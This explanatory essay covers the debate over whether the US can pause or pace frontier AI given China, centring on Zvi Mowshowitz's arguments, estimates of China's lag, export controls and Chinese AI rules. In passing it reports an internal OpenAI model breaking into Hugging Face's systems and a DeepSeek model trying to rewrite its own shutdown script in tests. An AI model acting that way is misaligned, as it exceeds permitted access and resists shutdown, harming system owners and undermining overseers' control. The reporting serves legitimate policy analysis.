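# Will China pause or cooperate on AI safety? Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to the objection

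## The objection, and what Mowshowitz proposes

The China objection is the claim that the United States should not pause or restrict advanced AI, because China would not do the same and would gain the lead. A pause here means a halt in training AI models more powerful than existing ones, either for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. Critics of such proposals have raised the objection since at least early 2023. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent making it at a public event on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

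Zvi Mowshowitz has been answering the objection for most of that time. He has covered AI since early 2023 in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, through numbered news roundups (the 161st came out in March 2026) and long posts on single events. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* (2023), introduced him as someone who turns a large volume of news into clear summaries.

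### The argument in four premises

People usually state the objection in a sentence. Written out, it has four premises:

1. China is close enough behind the United States to overtake it during a pause.
2. China would keep going if the United States stopped.
3. The two countries could not agree to stop together, or could not check that the other side was keeping the agreement.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risk that a pause avoids.

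Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the strongest versions of the first and last of these in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He wrote that China "isn't at all out of the game yet" and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If China could not catch up during a pause, America would lose little even if China refused to stop. If China also stopped, out of self-interest or under a treaty, America would lose no ground. And someone who expects hastily built AI to kill everyone, whoever builds it, would see little benefit in America building it first. The premises can also hold for one kind of pause and fail for another, since America's lead may last through a six-month pause but not a five-year one.

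Mowshowitz disputes the first three. He argues that China is well behind and has mostly imitated, that it has its own reasons to want to slow AI down (*AI 8*, 2023), and that an agreement is possible if governments prepare for one. He says much less about the fourth, and comes closer to conceding it than rebutting it.

### The March 2023 letter

The objection became a standard reply in the spring of 2023. On March 29 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, including Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.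 Meyer (2023) reported the next day, in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, that much of the early commentary was critical.

In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023), Robert Wright quotes a Microsoft executive who made the China version of the criticism to a Vox reporter. The executive did not believe "for a moment" that the Chinese institutions competing with American ones would slow down because Americans had decided to.

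Mowshowitz supported the letter, with reservations, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023). He thought the pause would do very little. It would barely reduce anyone's lead, he argued, and if it did, "the lead wasn't worth much." Labs could keep collecting data, refining their techniques and building products on GPT-4, so the next model, trained six months late, would benefit from almost six months of progress. The pause also didn't need a law, because by his count at most four labs could train a model beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, and they could simply agree to it.

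Mowshowitz wanted the pause to serve as practice. He considered lack of faith in other parties the biggest barrier to coordination, and companies that had once agreed to hold back would know that such agreements were possible. He accepted that GPT-5 was unlikely to threaten human survival and that the call for a pause might therefore be early, but he thought that by the time it was no longer early, it would be too late.

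He also explained why he chose training as the thing to stop. Training a large model is slow and expensive and requires a lot of specialized equipment and scarce expertise, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. Once a model exists, a small group can build on it cheaply, and if its developer has published the weights (the trained parameters that make it run), almost nobody can control what happens next. He argued that limits at those later stages would be a "much easier place for China or others to disregard the agreement."

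That remark is nearly all he wrote about China in the post. The lead he was discussing was mainly OpenAI's lead over its American competitors. One reader complained in a comment that he had "totally ignored" the danger that a rival power, China being the most visible, would gain an insurmountable advantage from unrestricted research. That is a fair criticism of the post. Mowshowitz conceded that a longer pause would need more careful thought, especially if people doubted that it would last, but he did not connect the point to China.

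Mowshowitz discussed China more directly on a podcast soon afterwards. According to the host's notes, published as *Should we halt progress in AI?* (2023), he said that China was substantially behind because of American export controls on chips and the Communist Party's heavy-handedness, and would not catch up in six months. In the same notes, he also argues that China needs AI mostly because everyone else has it, so it would benefit if everyone stopped and might well join a moratorium. The notes are the host's compressed account, but they fit what Mowshowitz was writing at the time.

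### Cowen's warning, and the premise Mowshowitz leaves standing

His most prominent opponent that month was Tyler Cowen, the economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. A few days before the letter appeared, Cowen had argued that AI could extend American hegemony for a while, a matter "of critical importance", and asked whether Americans should wait and "get a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people want). He also saw no prospect of international cooperation on AI, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

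Mowshowitz went through the essay passage by passage in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* (2023). He answered the claim that no deal with China was possible with "not with that attitude we can't", and added that the attitude would itself make the race faster and less safe. He was "not convinced" that China could make real progress without copying, and not convinced that coordination was hopeless. He admitted that he had no solution to the coordination problem, and pointed out that nobody had one for alignment either.

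Mowshowitz then considered the possibility that Cowen was right. He imagined, using numbers he said he did not endorse, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. He also imagined that the odds are equal but a Chinese success brings a totalitarian future. In such cases, he wrote, perhaps there is no way out, and America should "with heavy hearts do the most dangerous thing that has ever been done." He demanded that people who reach this conclusion admit how large a risk they are accepting.

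Mowshowitz allows that a Chinese lead could be worse than an American one, but he disputes that those are the only two options. His own figures can be used to show why this matters. Suppose a pause that China joins would cut the risk to 10%, while a pause that China ignores would give it the lead and raise the risk to 75%. Pausing then beats racing only if the chance of China joining is above roughly 38%. But if the pause is too short for China to overtake, the 75% risk doesn't apply, and even a slim chance of Chinese agreement is worth trying for. The argument about the worst outcome therefore depends on how far behind China is and whether it would agree to pause.

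Wright, an ally on this point, did attack the last premise directly. In Nonzero he argued that America would most likely lose to China if careless deployment of AI threw American society into chaos while China, moving more cautiously, stayed intact. On that view, "Because China" is a reason to slow down. The scenario involves social disruption rather than extinction, so it may persuade people who find Mowshowitz's fears far-fetched.

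Cowen kept pressing the objection after the letter came out. In *The permanent pause?* (2023) he faulted the signatories for ignoring America's responsibility to stay ahead of "potentially hostile foreign powers", and recalled the Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. His April 3 column, *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), added that a pause would damage national security and drain talent from leading firms. Cowen was also concerned about countries other than China. In *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023) he asked what Israel or Japan would do if their most important ally stopped work, and suggested that models might spread to more countries as a result. Mowshowitz replied to *The permanent pause?* that the proposed pause was not a government program, and that Cowen was asking too much of a two-page letter. He compared this to refusing to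 call for a ceasefire until both sides had settled the trade agreements that would follow the peace.

### What he asks for now

Mowshowitz later became more cautious about pausing than he had been in 2023. "I do not believe we should pause now," he wrote in *AI 161 Part 2* (2026), at the end of March. He opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's newly proposed moratorium on American data centers because he thought the alternatives to building them in America were worse. He wanted a technical and diplomatic foundation that would let governments pause if necessary and recognize when it was necessary.

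On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models, asked for much the same thing in a short open letter. The first count was 1,224 signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories believed that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and the institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier." Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of development, which may involve slowing it without stopping it.

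Mowshowitz called the frontier lab employees' open letter the most important in years. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), he praised the signatories above all for separating preparing the means to slow down from slowing down now, because opponents like to conflate the two. A person can support the preparation while doubting that the time to slow down has come or ever will.

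Shortly before the letter, an internal OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz set out his position before and after that hack. Until then, he wrote, he would have opposed forcing labs to slow down for the sake of it, because the tools were poor and the time was not right. He would have supported moving more resources into alignment and safety, which he thought would also benefit the labs commercially, and laying the groundwork for cooperation between companies and between governments. He would also have required better transparency and testing, and made any lab that failed the tests stop frontier training until it could pass.

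After the hack, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to "halt and catch fire" to fix severe misalignment, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to do the same. He thought the groundwork had become more urgent, but he still did not call for an immediate general pause.

Mowshowitz has changed his methods more than his aim. In 2023 he would have been "very happy" to see a voluntary six-month pause, mainly as practice. By 2026 he wanted that practice to come from diplomacy, monitoring and technical work, and wanted actual halts only for labs that could not show their models were safe.

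### What the objection still reaches

Bessent's argument is about an American halt that China does not match, which the July letter does not propose. The letter says that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The objection starts from the same point, but the letter concludes that if nobody can stop alone, somebody should work out how to stop together. American labs keep training while that work goes on, so they give up no lead. If China then refuses, America has spent some effort on tools it can use only at home or not at all.

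Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, satirizes the confusion in a dialogue where a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause, with monitoring on both sides, and an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral one. Alexander quoted the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger to show that prominent advocates want China included. Mowshowitz said the debate mostly goes this way, though he acknowledged that there are good objections too. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks the United States and China are "all you'd need to begin with" for an agreement.

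The premise about agreement remains largely persuasive, however, because a tool for pacing is of little use if one side will not use it or can cheat undetected. MTS Live's *America First* (2026) accepted the case for building the tools early but still expected international cooperation to fail, citing the World Trade Organization as an example, as Cowen had. In *AI 161 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complained that skeptics argue in a circle: some say an agreement is impossible because nobody could enforce it, while others say enforcement is not worth discussing because nobody will agree. He thinks governments could do a lot to track computing power and detect large training runs if they cared enough. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, believe that no futuristic technology is needed and that the two countries could simply give auditors comprehensive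 access to the major AI companies. The difficulty would then be political rather than technical, and it may be just as great.

In September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must slow itself down and asking Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Mowshowitz's program contains the same tension, since he wants both negotiations with China and stricter enforcement of the export controls. There is a decent case for combining the two, because the controls protect the lead that makes it safe to take time to negotiate, but Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back.

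Some people defend stopping first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a lab should halt its capability research alone, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if others do not follow. The China objection applies directly to that plan, although the promise to resume limits the damage. It also applies to part of Mowshowitz's plan. A rule that makes an American lab stop training when it fails a safety test does not bind Chinese labs, and neither does a decision by OpenAI to shut down and repair its models. His defense there has to be the one he gave in 2023, that a halt of some months does little harm if the rival is far enough behind.

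## How far behind China is, and what the gap can prove

The objection's first premise is that China could overtake America during a pause. Mowshowitz begins his answer with the lag, which is how long the best Chinese models take to match the best American ones. He also regards Chinese developers as fast followers, which advance mainly by reproducing what the leader has already shown to work. China would therefore have to catch up before it could overtake, and it has little practice at leading, so America has room for safety measures. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025) he wrote that America is not "in danger of 'losing' every time we breathe on the situation."

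### From years to months

*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs, made an early version of the argument. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China to make faster progress. The essay called such fears overblown. Chinese researchers had told its authors that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The models also depended on foreign research and hardware. Of those the authors studied, 17 used Nvidia chips and only three used Chinese ones.

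That estimate now looks too high. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and on that index Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, well short of two years. The essay was right about who was leading, since every model at the frontier of the index over that period was American.

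In mid-2024 Andrew Burns, posting on the forum LessWrong, called the reassurance from Mowshowitz and the independent writer Gwern Branwen "absolute nonsense". Burns pointed to Kling, a startlingly realistic Chinese video generator, and to a language model from a year-old Chinese company that had entered the top ten of a leaderboard based on users' votes. He thought Western labs had no lasting advantage because China could copy, steal or brute-force whatever they did. Burns was paraphrasing Mowshowitz, and one commenter in the thread understood Mowshowitz's main argument differently, as being that China is willing to regulate AI, so America can regulate it too.

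Another commenter replied that people had been predicting Chinese dominance for almost a decade, but the next big thing never came from China. This commenter regularly asked China hawks to name three Chinese achievements that matched the Western frontier, and had received about one legitimate answer. Branwen made a similar case that year, describing Chinese labs as "mostly just chasing Western taillights" because that was less risky.

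Burns had put a 60% chance on a Chinese model topping the leaderboard by the end of 2024. According to the State of AI Report, none had taken and held first place by mid-2026, although several had reached the top five. The forecast failed, but Burns's broader complaint that many arguments for ignoring China assumed it would stay "perpetually a few steps behind" has held up better, as the gap was narrowing.

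### DeepSeek

The hardest test of the argument from China's lag came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1 and published its weights. The model roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI model that works through problems step by step before answering. About a week later, investors panicked and Nvidia lost 17% of its value in a day, more than $500 billion, partly because of reports that DeepSeek had needed only $5.5 million.

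Mowshowitz thought r1 was very good and that people had badly misunderstood the $5.5 million figure. In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), he explained that it was the market price of the computing time for one training run, which produced v3, the model underneath r1. It left out the cost of building DeepSeek's own cluster of chips, the further training that turned v3 into r1, the data, and the engineers who worked out the methods.

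He also did not think DeepSeek had made compute (chips and processing time) less important. The same methods with more compute would have given better results, and American labs, which had more compute, could now borrow the methods. He judged DeepSeek "a chaser here, not a pioneer, except in compute efficiency", and passed on an estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk that chasers need a tenth of the compute. That estimate explains how China got so close with fewer chips, but it is also awkward for his side, because it implies that the leader needs ten times as much compute for each step as the rival who copies it.

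David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that r1 proved President Trump right to rescind Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." He added, "Obviously not." Mowshowitz called this kind of response "the biggest danger of all". He feared that America would give up on making powerful AI safe for fear of falling behind, and that the government might even press labs to drop their own safety work. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", the Cold War scare about a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

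By May, Mowshowitz estimated that DeepSeek had been four to six months behind at its closest, which fits Epoch AI's figures. He expected the company to struggle to keep pace as training costs rose, and thought China would be much further behind without it. A year later, China's strongest model came from a different company, Moonshot AI, so the country no longer depended on one exceptional lab.

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, accused the rationalist community of systematically underestimating China and then failing to admit it. It cited, among other examples, a claim by Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of restricting AI, that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that the remark was two years old and that the world had got worse since then.

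One commenter who sympathized with the post agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI too far behind to matter, and that the openness of Chinese models had surprised them. But the commenter told the author that the claim that the West cannot usefully slow down because China won't follow "is still your own theory." The commenter was right about the logic, since a lab's skill is little evidence of whether its government would accept a deal. The post still seriously weakens the reply that China is too far behind to matter, because people can no longer support a pause on the grounds that China can't compete.

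### The lag in late 2026

The best recent estimate of the gap in months comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is a reasonable indirect measure of China's position because the strongest open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla.

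Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on July 16. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, considered it probably the most capable Chinese model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on an independent index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12.

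A joint American and British government test of hacking ability gave a very different result. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The test covered only one field, but one that matters a great deal to anyone worried about a Chinese lead.

Many headlines give the gap as a percentage:

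- The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7% in April, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in May 2023.
- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record.

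The three figures clearly don't measure the same thing, or April's 2.7% would have been the record. None of them converts into months, since a model can be a few points behind on a test where every model scores near the top and still be far behind on harder work. All three point to China closing the gap, as does the headline of the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

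A fair estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months in general ability, and by more in hacking. This may understate the American lead, because public rankings leave out internal models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

The gap in compute is much larger. Colin Kahl wrote in Foreign Affairs that American firms have about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10%. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones but argued that America would keep its advantage, because total compute determines how widely a country can use AI. That advantage matters less if the fear is that China will be first to build a dangerously capable system, because a rival with an equally good model is already close, even with fewer chips.

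### What a pause would do to the lead

A simple formula shows what the lag can and cannot prove. Let L be America's lead in months and P the length of an American pause that China ignores. Let r be the follower's catch-up rate, the number of months of the leader's earlier progress that it covers in each month of the pause. The lead that remains is

L − rP

Suppose, for illustration, that America leads by nine months and pauses for six. If China advances at America's pre-pause pace (r = 1), America resumes with a three-month lead. At half that pace (r = 0.5), the lead is six months. The table adds the two Epoch AI averages.

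| Lead before a six-month pause | Lead left if r = 1 | Lead left if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | China ahead by 2 months | 1 month |

In 2023 Mowshowitz could say that a six-month pause would not let China catch up, and the arithmetic supported him. With a four-month lead, whether China would catch up during such a pause depends on r, the number of months by which the gap shrinks per month of pause. A nine-month lead would survive a five-year pause only if r stayed below 0.15.

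There are good reasons to expect r to fall. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared China to a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, and predicted that its progress would slow if innovation slowed elsewhere. Followers save money by copying what worked and skipping the experiments that failed. When the leader stops, the follower has no new results to copy and has to fund its own failed experiments.

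But r would probably not fall as soon as a pause began, because China would still have the whole lead to copy and American models would remain available to study. (OpenAI has alleged, without publishing evidence, that DeepSeek built its model partly by distillation, or training on the outputs of one of OpenAI's models.) Suppose the lead is four months, and China closes it at full speed, then continues at half speed because it now has to invent. It would end a six-month pause one month ahead. The slipstream effect would therefore slow China mainly after it had caught up.

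Nobody knows how far r would fall if the leaders stopped, because they never have. In the comments on Mowshowitz's May 2025 post, Thane Ruthenis argued that DeepSeek had only reverse-engineered and optimized. Another commenter, sanxiyn, replied that the design of DeepSeek's models was quite innovative and that its founder had set out to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. The narrowing percentages suggest that Chinese labs have recently been improving faster than American ones, which would put r above 1 while there is something to copy.

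### What safety rules cost

Most of the rules that Congress and the states have considered would not stop anyone from training a model. The main bills would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Alexander, 2025) estimates that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, roughly 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI labs told Alexander that delay and complexity would matter more, and suggested a total of 1%. He added another 1% for later requirements such as outside audits.

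Alexander thought America had about ten times China's compute. If training cost 2% more, a company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best could train one 9.8 times the size. On his figures, chip sales matter far more. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. He found it odd that some of the people who warn that safety rules will make America lose the race also want to sell China the chips.

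Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of this but rejected the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the main burden of a rule is lost speed, which a budget does not show. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate. He also considered it shaky to assume that China is a "fast follower", because it leads in electric cars and solar panels, and its government can redirect capital very quickly once it decides something matters.

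Krishnan is right that we should measure speed, since the lead consists of time. But he doesn't say how much the current bills would slow labs down, and we can't estimate that from the Facebook comparison. If the rules made American labs 5% slower, the labs would lose about 0.6 months of progress a year. With a seven-month lead, that is tolerable for a while, but less so every year it continues. Alexander's 1% estimate is therefore a good argument for the disclosure and testing rules he considered. It doesn't cover Mowshowitz's proposal to make a lab stop frontier training when it fails a test, because that delay would last until the lab passed.

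### Whether a smaller gap favors a deal

If the lead keeps shrinking, the case for slowing down alone gets weaker, but Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the case for slowing down together gets stronger. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at the starting line, should probably run. Two runners who start level should agree to call the race off, because each has a serious chance of being shot. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a joint AI lab, so that both get the most powerful systems at the same time.

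They consider the objection that AI may have "momentum". If AI speeds up the development of better AI, each extra month of lead is worth more than the last, and racing looks more attractive. They answer that two level competitors are on the flattest part of the curve of a lead's value against its length, where extra effort gains the least and the rival can match it. This answer seems too quick, because a government that expects the steep part to come soon has a reason to push through the flat part. The signatories of the July letter thought the steep part might come soon.

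The argument also needs both governments to believe that they are level. Washington can take its share of the world's compute as evidence that it is winning, and the trend can persuade Beijing to wait. Still, unlike the lag reply, Goldstein and Salib's argument gives advocates of restraint a reason to negotiate that still applies if China catches up.

### The dispute over chip exports

Mowshowitz would rather keep the lead. In his May 2025 post, he attacked the Trump administration for scrapping Biden's "diffusion rule", which had limited how many advanced chips countries could buy according to their tier. He expected chips sold to Malaysia or the Gulf states to end up serving China, and he rejected the argument that America should sell chips to protect its share of the chip market. He wrote that Nvidia could sell everything it made to friendlier buyers, and disclosed that he owned Nvidia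 shares. In the formula, export controls should increase L and reduce r.

Mowshowitz opened the post by accusing the government of being determined to lose the race in the name of winning it, and said that anyone who puts winning first should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found this bizarre coming from someone worried about the race. "Isn't this exactly the opposite of what would promote crucial international cooperation on AI?" he asked in the comments. He didn't see why Mowshowitz should help opponents who were hurting their own cause.

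A commenter called orthonormal defended the post as a conditional argument, saying that Mowshowitz does not think anyone should build superintelligence soon but was showing people who do that their own goal requires chip controls. This reading explains the opening, but not the whole post. Mowshowitz also wrote, speaking for himself, "I strongly want America to have the lead" in the most capable AI, and he treats the lead as worth protecting in itself.

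Ruthenis went further than Ngo and welcomed American mistakes that slowed American labs, even if China got some of the chips, reasoning that China would use them less dangerously. Ruthenis conceded that one argument for the controls was more solid, which is that the West can more easily enforce a ban on building superintelligence, or negotiate one with China, if it holds the chips. But for that to work, Washington would have to be willing to offer access to chips as part of a deal.

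## What China's AI rules show about its willingness to restrain AI

The objection's second premise is that China would keep developing AI if America stopped. In 2023, Mowshowitz's main evidence against this was that the Chinese government was already hindering its own AI companies, which a government intent on racing regardless of the consequences would not do.

### The April 2023 draft

On April 11, 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Earlier CAC rules had focused on outputs that threatened national security. The draft went further, as Huang and Curl explain in *Decoding China’s Ambitious Generative AI Regulations*, by requiring models to be "accurate and true", to follow a set worldview ("core socialist values") and to avoid discriminating by race, faith or gender.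 It also made companies responsible for the legality of their training data. No language model could meet the accuracy requirement, since all of them sometimes make things up. The rules applied to research and development as well as use, according to DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

Later that month, in *AI 8*, Mowshowitz called the draft's restrictions "crippling". OpenAI had just said it was not training GPT-5. In his view, the leading American company and America's biggest foreign rival had each done "something not entirely unlike a pause", for internal reasons. He warned that the draft was not yet law and that anything could change, but he thought it showed what Chinese officials were at least willing to consider. He concluded that China would be "an eager partner in a negotiation."

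China specialists also took the draft seriously. According to ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Regulations*, it might "dramatically hinder" the development and release of Chinese language models.

### What the final rules left out

The final version, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), appeared in July and took effect on August 15. Six other agencies signed it, including the economic planning commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. It leaves out the draft's duty to check users' real identities and its limit on profiling them, according to Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

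A much more important change here is that the final rules exempt all research and development, as well as every application that does not face the public. *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, ranks the rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. It explains that the regulator's security-first approach had conflicted with China's economic and geopolitical ambitions, when American export controls were already making it hard for Chinese companies to get chips.

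This is a problem for Mowshowitz's argument. The draft rules did cover research, which a pause would have to stop, but the government removed research from them within three months, choosing progress in AI over control when the two conflicted.

Mowshowitz himself became more cautious. In July, in *AI #21* (2023), he quoted the new ban on content that might subvert state power or damage the national image. He thought the ban would be "a prohibitive hill to climb" if China enforced it, but he couldn't tell whether China would. The rules evidently weren't prohibitive, because two weeks after they took effect, the CAC let eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, launch their chatbots (Taipei Times, 2023).

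### A burden on products

The rules still create real work for companies. Before launching a public service that could influence public opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. One model may need several filings. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a consumer service and again as technology for business clients, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. App stores have to check that an app has registered before they list it. In one law firm's experience, cited in ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, the requirements apply to more services in practice than the text suggests.

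Officials also test the models. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies into a review of whether their models would "embody core socialist values". American companies faced nothing comparable at the time.

But these rules all apply at or near release. A company can train a model of any size and use it internally before it asks for permission to launch. The rules can slow development of the underlying technology only indirectly, by delaying revenue or taking up engineers' time.

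If that indirect effect were large, the lag should have grown after August 2023, but it shrank. This doesn't rule out a slowdown, since Chinese developers might have caught up even faster without the rules. But it does make it hard to argue that the rules held back capabilities much.

The same evidence supports Mowshowitz's more modest claim that America can regulate AI without losing its lead. Chinese companies had to get approval before releasing their products and still gained on American companies that didn't, which suggests a country can require some testing without falling behind. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would halt training, which would be a far greater sacrifice than delaying a launch.

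### Rules about content and rules about catastrophe

China has kept adding AI rules since 2023. In June of that year, its cabinet planned a comprehensive AI law, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. China has instead built a "dense web" of administrative rules and duties for platforms, according to Lawfare.

On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued some of China's newest AI rules, which cover AI companions that imitate people. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* calls them the world's first dedicated rules of their kind and says they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. This concern for users' welfare shows that Chinese regulators care about more than censorship, but it is very different from concern about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a permanent loss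 of control.

Labenz, the podcaster who interviewed Mowshowitz in 2023, found a deeper difference on a visit to China. American safety advocates ask what the worst person could do with a model whose weights anyone can download, while Chinese rules apply to the service that a business builds on the model. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes the Chinese reasoning as partly practical, because hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home. Labenz thinks both sides have a point. But a criminal group or a foreign government can afford the hardware, and rules for services don't cover them.

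Chinese AI companies long did very little about catastrophic risk. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on LessWrong, said that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before it published the weights of its v3.2 model, and that no leading Chinese company had a published safety policy. It added that the government already had the legal tools to require such policies.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risk, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model approved for the company's own website will now need separate approval before anyone can download its weights. About a week earlier, the safety group Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12% with them. People who download a model can run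 it without those filters, which is a good reason for the extra approval. But DeepSeek set this policy itself and can presumably change it.

### Does the motive matter?

Critics of the regulation reply say that China's rules exist to protect the Communist Party, and that a government can censor chatbots while racing to build the world's most powerful AI. Much evidence supports this. In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper on the origins of the rules, Matt Sheehan found that controlling information was a central goal of all three of China's main measures on algorithms and AI by then, though the measures also covered other matters.

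Mowshowitz conceded from the start, in *AI 8*, that the draft did not reflect concern about existential risk and that its main purpose was ideological purity. He thought China had reasons to slow down anyway.

The best way to complete his argument is to add that countries can sign a treaty for different reasons. If the Party sees powerful new AI as a threat to stability, it has a reason to limit Chinese models and to want limits on American ones. An American offer to stop training larger models if China stops too would then give Beijing something it values. China could comply by not training those models, even if it did no safety research and didn't believe AI could kill everyone.

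This argument is right about motives, but it depends on American AI threatening the Party in the same way that Chinese AI does. That is doubtful for chatbots, because China already blocks American ones and would gain little from a ban on them. The argument is stronger for AI that can break into computer systems, since blocking foreign websites offers little protection against an attack. Even then, Beijing could respond by building an equally capable model of its own.

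China might also fail to carry out a treaty it signed. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that proposals for AI treaties rarely engage with Chinese domestic politics, and that China's political economy gives clear reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail. It draws on cases such as technology regulation. The 2023 rules are a mild example of the problem, since one regulator's strict draft became a much looser rule after other agencies and the industry gave their input.

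### DeepSeek and the Party's interest in control

In January 2025, during the investor panic over DeepSeek, Mowshowitz made an argument that relied less on existing rules. DeepSeek had said it wanted to make open-source AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) "a reality for everyone". Cowen believed the company and asked what countermove the Party would make, which Mowshowitz thought was exactly the right question.

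Mowshowitz granted that Chinese regulation had so far focused on moderating content. He argued that this could not last, because moderation works on services, but anyone can run an open model outside them. He thought the Communist Party might enjoy the prestige of a Chinese success and had been happy to support open source where the stakes were low. But it wanted to stay in control, and it could not do that if everyone had AGI. He suggested that America might want to talk to China.

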